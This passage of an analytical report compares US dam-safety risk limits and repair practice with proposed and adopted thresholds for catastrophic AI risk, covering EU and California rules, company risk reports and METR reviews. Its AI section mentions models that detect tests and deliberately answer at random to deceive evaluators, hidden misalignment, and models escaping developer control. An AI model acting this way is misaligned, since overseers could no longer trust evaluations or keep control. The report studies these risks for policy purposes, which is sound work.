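| 3 | Moderate urgency: risk to life is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances | High: relatively high risk, often from a rare flood or earthquake |
| 4 | Low urgency: low risk, but the dam may not meet all engineering guidelines | Moderate: risk near the guidelines, or higher but with little confidence in the estimate |
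| 5 | Normal: meets all guidelines, and the remaining risk is tolerable | Low: routine monitoring is enough |

Neither agency ranks dams by estimated risk alone. Reclamation does not expect different teams' estimates to be fully consistent, so it also considers a dam's condition, how often the dangerous load occurs, and how confident the team is. Suppose two dams each have a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of failing. One is in good condition and would fail only in a severe earthquake, while the other already leaks muddy water on ordinary days. Reclamation would rate the leaking dam as more urgent.

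The Corps considers economic and environmental damage as well as deaths. It also keeps a dam out of class 5 if the dam does not meet an engineering guideline, even when the estimated risk is low.

This is a reasonable way to use estimates that could be several times too high or too low. But it makes the ratings harder for outsiders to check, because two officials could both follow the rules and still weigh the same evidence differently.

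### From a rating to a repair

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers began by screening its whole inventory of about 692 dams using information it already had. According to its archived web page *Dam Safety Program*, more than 300 of them, over 40%, were "actionable", meaning they posed moderate to extremely high risks. The Corps describes even a moderate-urgency dam as having an unacceptable risk to life in most circumstances, so most of the 300 were probably above its limits, at least according to this initial screening.

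Dams in classes 1 and 2, and sometimes class 3, then go through an issue evaluation study to establish whether the problem is real. The study can lead to a new class instead of a repair, and closer study was part of the reason Green Peter Dam moved from high risk to low. If the problem is real, a modification study compares ways to reduce the risk to tolerable levels. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers then asks Congress for construction money for that dam. Its regulation also provides for an evaluation after the work is finished.

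Reclamation follows a similar path. Most recommendations from the reviews it conducts every eight years are for gathering better information, such as soil samples or a new flood estimate. If the risk still looks high after further study, Reclamation compares possible repairs in a "corrective action study." Technical teams make the recommendations, an advisory team reviews them, and managers accept or reject them. Congress must approve any repair that costs more than $20 million. Until 2015, the threshold was $1.25 million.

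Cost influences the choice of repair even at dams whose risk exceeds the guidelines. Reclamation usually aims to reduce risk to a tenth of the guideline values, but it may accept a smaller reduction if that last tenfold drop would more than double the cost. For example, if $30 million would bring a dam's risk just within the guidelines and $70 million would bring it to a tenth of that level, the agency could choose the cheaper repair and spend the other $40 million on another dam.

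Reclamation does not let designers save money by leaving out a standard safety feature merely because the estimated risk would stay below the guideline without it. It calls this "a misuse of risk analysis".

How much local beneficiaries pay for a repair depends on why the dam is unsafe. When new flood or earthquake data or new engineering standards create the need for a repair, the local sponsor of a Corps dam pays only 15% of its usual share. When the dam has worn out, the sponsor pays the full share. If a sponsor's usual share of a $100 million repair were 40%, it would owe $6 million in the first case and $40 million in the second. Reclamation makes a similar distinction, charging those who benefit from the dam 15% of the cost of repairs that arise from new data or standards. Local sponsors therefore have a strong reason to argue about the cause, even though the danger downstream could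 be identical in both cases.

### What happens while a dam waits

Both agencies take interim measures to reduce the risk until they can finish a permanent repair. The Bureau of Reclamation lists its options roughly in order of cost. The cheapest are public education, a better emergency plan and closer monitoring. The middle options are stockpiling emergency materials, completing part of the repair early, doing temporary structural work and changing how operators release water. Holding the reservoir lower comes last and costs the most, because people lose stored water, power or recreation.

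Interim measures don't have to bring a dam within the guidelines. At the invented dam from earlier sections, internal erosion can start only if the reservoir rises above a critical level, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. If the operators kept the reservoir low enough to cut that chance to 0.5%, the erosion risk would fall by three quarters, from 0.0012 to 0.0003 expected deaths a year. If the earthquake risk stayed at 0.0015, the total would be 0.0018, still above the guideline of 0.001 but a third lower than before.

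Cost matters a good deal in the years when a dam is most dangerous. Reclamation's senior leaders weigh the cost of restricting a reservoir against the short-term benefit before deciding whether to do it, though they can act without that deliberation if a dam is deteriorating rapidly. The Corps requires interim measures to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and its review checklist calls for an estimate of the measures' benefits and costs at class 1 dams.

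Reclamation considers interim measures less urgent at a dam that is unlikely to fail but would kill many people, because the dam will probably survive until the repair is finished. But the expected harm from waiting can be just as large as at a dam that is more likely to fail but would kill fewer. Over ten years, a dam with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 20,000 people has 0.2 expected deaths, the same as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 20. Any argument for treating the deadlier dam as less urgent therefore has to depend on how hard it is to reduce the risk of such an unlikely failure.

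### The backlog

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) counts 366 high- and significant-hazard dams at 243 facilities. Of 15 active repair projects, eight were under construction or being closed out and seven had not reached construction. If each project is at a different facility, Reclamation is repairing or preparing to repair about 6% of the facilities.

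Funding varies widely from year to year. The Bureau of Reclamation's budget for 2027 gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 182.6 | 73.2 | 102.0 |
| Safety evaluations of existing dams | 27.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 |

In 2019, Reclamation estimated that its current repairs would cost $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion through 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Spread evenly, that is about $120 million to $160 million a year. The 2025 amount was above this range, and the 2026 amount and 2027 request are below it. The 2021 infrastructure law also provided money for dam safety, so the annual budget lines may not include everything Reclamation can spend.

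The Corps has a larger backlog. Eric Halpin, then its special assistant for dam and levee safety, told Defense Media Network that its dams needed $26 billion in repairs and that the Corps received about $500 million a year for the repairs. At that rate, the work would have taken 52 years, even if prices had stayed the same and no other dam had developed a problem. Halpin's figures are several years old.

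A long queue weakens the promise to meet the limits whatever the cost. The Corps does not cancel a repair because its benefit-cost ratio is poor, but it can leave the dam in the queue. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and waits 16 years for its repair to be finished, it has about a 1.6% chance of failing in that time, unless interim measures reduce the risk.

### Three Corps repairs

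Wolf Creek Dam, on the Cumberland River in Kentucky, stands on limestone full of caves and channels. In the late 1960s, sinkholes and muddy water appeared near the dam, and in the 1970s the Corps built a concrete wall down into the rock to block seepage. Water later seeped around and beneath the wall. A failure could have flooded towns as far downstream as Nashville, and the Corps put the dam in its most urgent class.

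In January 2007 the Corps lowered the reservoir, Lake Cumberland, to 43 feet below its normal summer level. It then built a longer, deeper wall, finishing in 2013, and let the lake return to its normal level in summer 2014. The project cost about $594 million. The lower lake hurt marinas and other tourist businesses for seven years, so their owners bore a large part of the cost of protecting people downstream.

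Isabella Dam, above Bakersfield in California, had seepage, a spillway too small for an extreme flood, and an active fault beneath its auxiliary dam. The Corps limited the reservoir to just under two-thirds of its capacity in 2006 and completed the main repairs in 2022. In wet years during that time, farmers and water districts could store less water.

The dispute was sharper at Herbert Hoover Dike, which surrounds Lake Okeechobee in Florida and protects nearby farming towns. In 2008, partly because the dike was in poor condition, the Corps adopted a plan that kept the lake lower. This meant releasing more water toward the Atlantic and Gulf coasts in wet periods, and coastal residents blamed the releases for algae and damage to their estuaries. Farmers and cities that depended on the lake worried about water shortages in dry years.

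The towns were in real danger, and FEMA (2020) reports that officials ordered evacuations in 2017 because water might have washed over the dike. The Corps finished the main rehabilitation in early 2023 and adopted a new plan for the lake in 2024. The limits on risk to life helped show that the dike needed work, but they could not determine how to divide the losses from a lower lake among the coasts, the farms and the cities. A net-benefit test would at least have counted those losses in one calculation, although it would not have made the division fair.

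Reclamation can sometimes make a repair more attractive to local water users by adding storage at the same time. Since 2015, the law has let it add other project benefits to a safety modification if the beneficiaries pay for them. Reclamation is strengthening B.F. Sisk Dam in California against earthquakes, and a related project would raise the dam further to store more water. Under Reclamation's guidelines, a change made for a purpose other than safety should not appreciably increase the total risk, so the added storage should not undo the safety gained from the repair.

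### The Oroville spillway incident

The most expensive recent lesson came from Oroville Dam, which the State of California owns and operates under a license from FERC. In February 2017, more water flowed into the reservoir than forecasters had expected. The operators opened the gates of the main spillway, and its concrete chute began to break apart. The reservoir then rose until water flowed over the emergency spillway, which has no gates, and began to erode the rock that supported it.

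Officials feared a large uncontrolled release and ordered the evacuation of nearly 190,000 people. The operators sent more water down the broken main spillway until the reservoir was low enough to be safe. The dam never breached, but the Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the emergency response and repairs at $1.1 billion.

The engineers who dismissed the risk of a broken chute before 2017 did not trace its consequences far enough. Damage to the main spillway made operators reluctant to use it, which sent water over the emergency spillway, where erosion could have led to the kind of release the engineers were trying to identify.

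A panel that examined FERC's role concluded that its inspection process would catch most serious problems if inspectors did it properly. But it also found that several failures in the previous decade had occurred because owners and inspectors overlooked technical details, including parts of spillways and features of the original design. FERC then looked for similar spillways at other dams it regulates and found 27 with safety concerns of varying seriousness. In 2022 it changed its rules so that independent engineers alternate between ordinary inspections and a much deeper assessment, which reviews the original design and construction history and includes a risk analysis.

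The Bureau of Reclamation responded by having its teams also analyze "dam safety incidents", which are unlikely to kill anyone directly but are visible and unusual enough to cause public alarm or disruption, serious economic or environmental damage, or interference with the agency's work. Teams describe step by step how an incident could happen, as they do for a failure. They may reconsider a failure mode they had dismissed as too unlikely, because its early stages alone could cause an incident. An incident usually takes fewer steps than a failure, so it is usually more likely.

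Teams place each possible incident on a four-by-four chart of likelihood and economic cost, then consider whether to act on those that are relatively likely and costly. The chart has no line separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and Reclamation accepts that it may sometimes be better to pay for the damage if the incident happens.

Limits on deaths are of little use for incidents that are costly but kill nobody. Suppose a spillway has a 1 in 200 yearly chance of an incident that would cost $1.1 billion without killing anyone or breaching the dam. That risk adds nothing to annualized life loss or to the dam's failure probability. Yet its expected cost is $5.5 million a year, which over 50 years at 3% interest would justify spending about $140 million on prevention. Reclamation's new process comes close to a rough cost-benefit comparison for such cases, because its life-safety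 guidelines set no threshold for them.

The wider definition would have kept the broken chute on the list at Oroville, but it would not necessarily have led anyone to discover how weak the chute was or to predict what the operators would do once it broke. Those tasks depend on reading old designs carefully and imagining how people will behave in an emergency.

### Have the guidelines made dams safer?

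Large federal dams fail too rarely for their failure record to show directly whether the guidelines have made them safer. Reclamation adopted its interim guidelines in 1997. If each of its 360 higher-hazard dams and dikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, there would be about a 35% chance of no failures in the 29 years since. If the guidelines had made each one ten times less likely to fail, that chance would be about 90%. Having no failures would therefore be only modest evidence of a tenfold improvement. Reclamation would need about 83 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the average yearly chance of failure per structure was below 1 in 10,000.

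National statistics cannot show whether the guidelines made the Corps' and Reclamation's dams safer. States reported 270 dam failures and 581 lesser incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, but reporting is voluntary and federal agencies own only about 3% of the dams in the national inventory.

The agencies estimate lower risks after repairs, but they rely on the same kind of judgment before and after, so a team that overestimated the original danger would also overestimate the improvement. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers says its Risk Management Center has saved taxpayers "billions of dollars" by directing money to the most critical structures. The Corps does not give the calculation, which would have to compare its actual spending with what it would have spent under the old design standards.

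Better evidence comes from an organization's first review of all the dams it is responsible for. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that FERC had concentrated on individual dams and urgent incidents without analyzing risk across all the dams it regulates. FERC then screened 754 high- and significant-hazard dams and reported in 2021 that it had started 24 projects to deal with the risks it found. The screening drew attention to problems that the dam-by-dam approach had not yet addressed, but it doesn't show how many failures the projects will prevent.

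Ranking probably brings the largest benefit, because the queue is so long. For example, an owner might have 50 dams that need repairs of equal cost, enough money to fix one a year, and 80% of the total risk in just 10 of the dams. If the owner fixed them in random order, each unit of risk would last an average of 25.5 years before a repair removed it. Fixing the 10 worst dams first would reduce that average to 10.5 years and cut expected deaths during the program by almost 60%, without any extra money.

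The owner could repair its most dangerous dams first without a tolerable-risk limit, as long as its estimates were good enough to distinguish those dams from the rest. It could also rank repairs by lives saved per dollar. The limit matters more for the less dangerous dams toward the end of the queue, because under it some of them still need repairs that a net-benefit test would reject. With decades of work ahead, the Corps may not reach many of those dams for a long time.

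The weakest part of the system is still its dependence on human judgment. The independent team that investigated Oroville criticized risk analysis for relying too heavily on engineering judgment that is "inherently fallible". Reclamation replies that its estimates need only be good enough to guide decisions. The agencies could get a useful test of that claim within years instead of generations by comparing incidents, which are far more common than failures. If dams in the urgent classes later had more muddy leaks, broken gates and emergency repairs than dams in the low-urgency classes, the ratings would reflect real differences in danger.

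## What limits on catastrophic AI risk have been proposed or adopted?

The European Union, California and the leading AI companies have adopted rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. None of these rules sets a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe, whereas the dam guidelines set one for dam failures. Most name dangerous abilities that call for extra safeguards, or define how much harm would count as catastrophic. Researchers have proposed limits closer to those for dams, and in late 2026 the heads of two AI companies proposed their own.

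### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 1 in 1,000. A capability threshold requires safeguards or a halt once a model can perform a specified task, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

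Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew this distinction early, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They considered risk thresholds more principled because a model's abilities are only a rough guide to harm, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society defends itself. But it is much easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the chance that someone will use it to kill people. That chance is hard to estimate because there have been few AI accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists.

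Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, a government might accept an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and estimate a 1 in 50 chance per year that some group seriously attempts one. A model that raised the group's chance of success by 5 percentage points would raise the yearly risk by the full 1 in 1,000, so testers could check whether a model gives that much help. If the true chance of an attempt were 1 in 5, the same capability threshold would allow ten times the intended risk.

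They also warned that a company has an incentive to produce low estimates of risk if its next release depends on them. One of their remedies is to have different experts estimate each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them while estimates remain unreliable.

A limit for AI could be copied from many other industries, but their limits differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels uses 1 in a billion. Reclamation's threshold of 1 in a million for a dam lies between them.

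### Proposals that borrow from other industries

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation. They mention dams only as a warning, because the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams after Teton and other dams had failed. The US nuclear regulator wants the chance of reactor core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, the same figure the dam agencies use for dam failure.

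Behrens and Özcan found that in all four industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies define the acceptable risk themselves and have no duty to demonstrate safety before a release. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice. Dams fit the normal pattern less well than their four examples, since the Corps and Reclamation also set their own limits and largely judge their own compliance. However, the two agencies answer to Congress and don't compete for customers.

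Company rules can also differ from each other and change quickly. Behrens and Özcan compared them in 2024 and found that Anthropic, which develops Claude, would halt development of a model that could help a science student create a pathogen, while OpenAI would halt only its release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

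Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed the most specific numbers in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley. They reviewed existing policies, held a roundtable and a workshop with outside experts, and recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would treat a model as intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.

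Testers would measure this with an "uplift study". One group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, a second group uses both the internet and the model, and specialists grade the plans. If the specialists gave the first group's plans a 10% chance of success and the second group's 40%, the model would exceed the threshold.

This measures how much a model helps an attacker, not the yearly risk to the public. If there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone attempts an attack, a rise of 25 percentage points adds a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a successful one. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10,000, the same rise adds only 1 in 40,000. Raman and colleagues chose cautious levels partly because they lacked reliable estimates of this kind. They would let regulators weigh benefits against substantial risks, but they think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk.

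Raman and colleagues are less confident about a threshold for deception. If a model can tell at least 60% of the time whether it is in a test or in real use, they would presume that it might deceive its evaluators, unless there was strong evidence that it was safe. A model could reach this threshold by chance, since one guessing at random would score 60% or more on a 20-question test about a quarter of the time. With 100 questions, that falls to about 3%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could answer at random on purpose, and a longer test would not prevent this.

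Many experts seem to want something like the British framework behind the dam guidelines. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. On the survey's scale, −2 means strong disagreement and 2 strong agreement:

| Statement | Average response |
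|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Thresholds in other industries should help set those for AI | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should help set them | 0.59 |
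| Thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

On average, the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (a score of 0). They did agree that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking (1.23).

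Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds were a good idea, because they never asked whether respondents thought so. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

### Rules that apply to developers now

The EU's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those that sign the code commit to specifying what risk they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with a model.

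The code does not state a maximum probability. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, but the developer chooses which levels are acceptable. It must do this in advance so that it can't relax its standards just before a release. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer makes the first judgment about compliance and sends a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to start in August 2026, include demanding access to a model and recalling it.

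California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain causes, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The law gives no number for how likely the harm may be, so it would mark a point on the horizontal axis of an F-N chart and leave the vertical axis blank.

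California law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds they set themselves. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't specify how strict the framework must be.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

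Companies mostly describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on the danger of its models acting against its intentions, concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks the same danger into a series of claims. Two of these are that severe hidden misalignment (a model broadly pursuing harmful aims without its developer knowing) is "very unlikely" and that, if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

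The argument resembles a dam engineer's event tree without the numbers, and the result depends heavily on how the words are interpreted. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that the model is misaligned and "somewhat likely" means a 70% chance that the safeguards work, there is a 0.3% chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail. If the words mean 5% and 55%, that chance is 2.25%, which is 7.5 times as high.

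A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The company also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an 11-month gap in a filter meant to catch misuse. A capability threshold could easily miss a problem like this, because the risk was higher than the company had thought even though the model's abilities had not changed.

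Anthropic judges its own compliance, with some outside review. It also writes the thresholds, and changed those for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done the most detailed outside reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report.

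The first review was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the "low" rating could stop being correct as soon as Anthropic builds a much stronger model.

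Jurkovic and colleagues based this review solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

METR had much more access for its next review, which concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

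This weakens the practical case for capability thresholds, that they are easier to check than risk. In this case, METR was more willing to accept Anthropic's judgment of the risk than its judgment of whether the models had crossed the threshold. This was partly because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so high scores no longer showed how capable they were.

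The public can't easily settle the question either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

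### Proposals to block or slow development

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

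Safety advocates called it weaker than the Frontier Act, the main bill already before Congress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

The word "imminent" could make the power hard to use. If a model had a 1% chance each year of causing a million deaths, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but a court might well decide that such an unlikely disaster was not imminent. The bill would also have put the burden of proof on the government, whereas British safety law makes the owner of a hazard justify leaving a risk in place.

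In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would directly limit the pace of development, but its effect on risk would depend on what developers and evaluators did with the time.

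David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8.

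These would be very general capability thresholds, since perplexity doesn't distinguish a model that is good at poetry from one that is good at virology. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

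### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Applying a risk threshold requires an estimate of the probability of harm, which researchers have tried to produce by building models and by asking experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, much as in an event tree for a dam. Tests of an AI model's hacking abilities would inform some of the probabilities. The paper's case study applies the method to phishing, which is tricking people into revealing passwords and other secrets.

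Such models also need an estimate of the risk without AI, which can be very uncertain too. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that an accidental laboratory release could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The highest rate is 23 times the lowest, and other researchers heavily contested both.

Experts disagree even more about AI itself. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

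In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, debated catastrophic risks for months. The median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Spread evenly over 78 years, those are annual risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

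Narrower questions produce estimates that are easier to use. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the same institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. Without those safeguards, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

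These figures are still opinions about something that has never happened. Most of the same specialists expected AI to reach that level no earlier than 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025.

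## Would a risk limit or a net-benefit test work better for catastrophic AI risk?

A risk limit works best for AI dangers that resemble dam failures, with a bounded death toll and a chain of events that people can study. Neither a risk limit nor a net-benefit test gives a dependable answer for human extinction. For extinction, the dam agencies' numbers are inconsistent with one another by a factor of 800 million, and the acceptable risk in published net-benefit models ranges from less than 0.01% to 97%.

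### The dam limits at 8 billion deaths

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The table applies three of the dam agencies' numbers to it, valuing each death at $13 million as in the earlier comparison of three dams:

| Dam rule | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Value of those deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized life loss of 0.001 (the diagonal) | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 | $13,000 |
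| Reclamation's floor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $104 billion |
| Individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $10.4 trillion |

These three rules work together for dams. But for an AI catastrophe that could kill 8 billion people, an official who wanted to apply "the dam standard" would first have to choose one of them, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

Nobody could check whether an AI system met the diagonal, which would limit the probability of a catastrophe to 1 in 8 trillion per year. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be almost 600 times the age of the universe. Reclamation found no reliable basis for estimating flood and earthquake hazards below about 1 in a million, a probability 8 million times as high.

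The floor is easier to state but harder to justify. Reclamation chose not to tighten its threshold further above 1,000 deaths, partly because it first had to repair dams that were more likely to fail. That reason is weak for an event that would kill 8 billion people.

Only the individual limit extends naturally to extinction, because a person's chance of dying doesn't depend on how many others die. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals its yearly probability. But the agencies never rely on this limit alone where many people are in danger. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about a 1% chance of extinction per century, and the limit doesn't count the people who would otherwise have been born.

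Even with this limit, forecasters today would disagree about whether the risk from AI is tolerable. In the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier, the superforecasters' median estimate works out to about 1 in 20,000 per year, within the limit, but the AI specialists' median is about 1 in 2,600 per year, almost four times the limit.

### Putting a price on the same risk

To pass a net-benefit test, an AI system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would need benefits of more than $10.4 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output. At the tournament's two median risk estimates, the required benefits would be about $5 trillion and $40 trillion a year.

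The value assigned to a life matters just as much. The $13 million figure is American. An American might well pay $1,300 a year to remove the 1 in 10,000 risk, but many people elsewhere have lower incomes and could not. If the worldwide average value were $2 million, the cost of that risk would fall to $1.6 trillion a year.

Future people can outweigh everything else in a net-benefit test. Counting one future person for each person alive doubles the cost. Counting a trillion future people at the same value brings it to $1,300 trillion a year, more than ten times the world's output. Discounting reduces this, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that extinction risk is itself a reason to discount. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, a benefit due in 100 years has only a 37% chance of reaching anyone. A higher extinction risk therefore reduces the weight of the distant future as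 a reason to prevent extinction.

### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to include AI's benefits in the calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. It should stop when

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

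where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra goods.

If the yearly risk is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should never start.

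The time it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption would then have to grow 55-fold, which would take 40 years and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. Society would then stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

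In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once and then enjoys growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. These are the highest chances of extinction it should accept:

| Risk aversion | AI doesn't affect death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes a large difference because, unlike extra consumption, it doesn't lose its value as people grow richer. Giving the future more weight, through a lower discount rate, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In a version of the model where AI brings unlimited consumption and risk aversion is 3, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises it from 27% to 91%.

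Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction worse.

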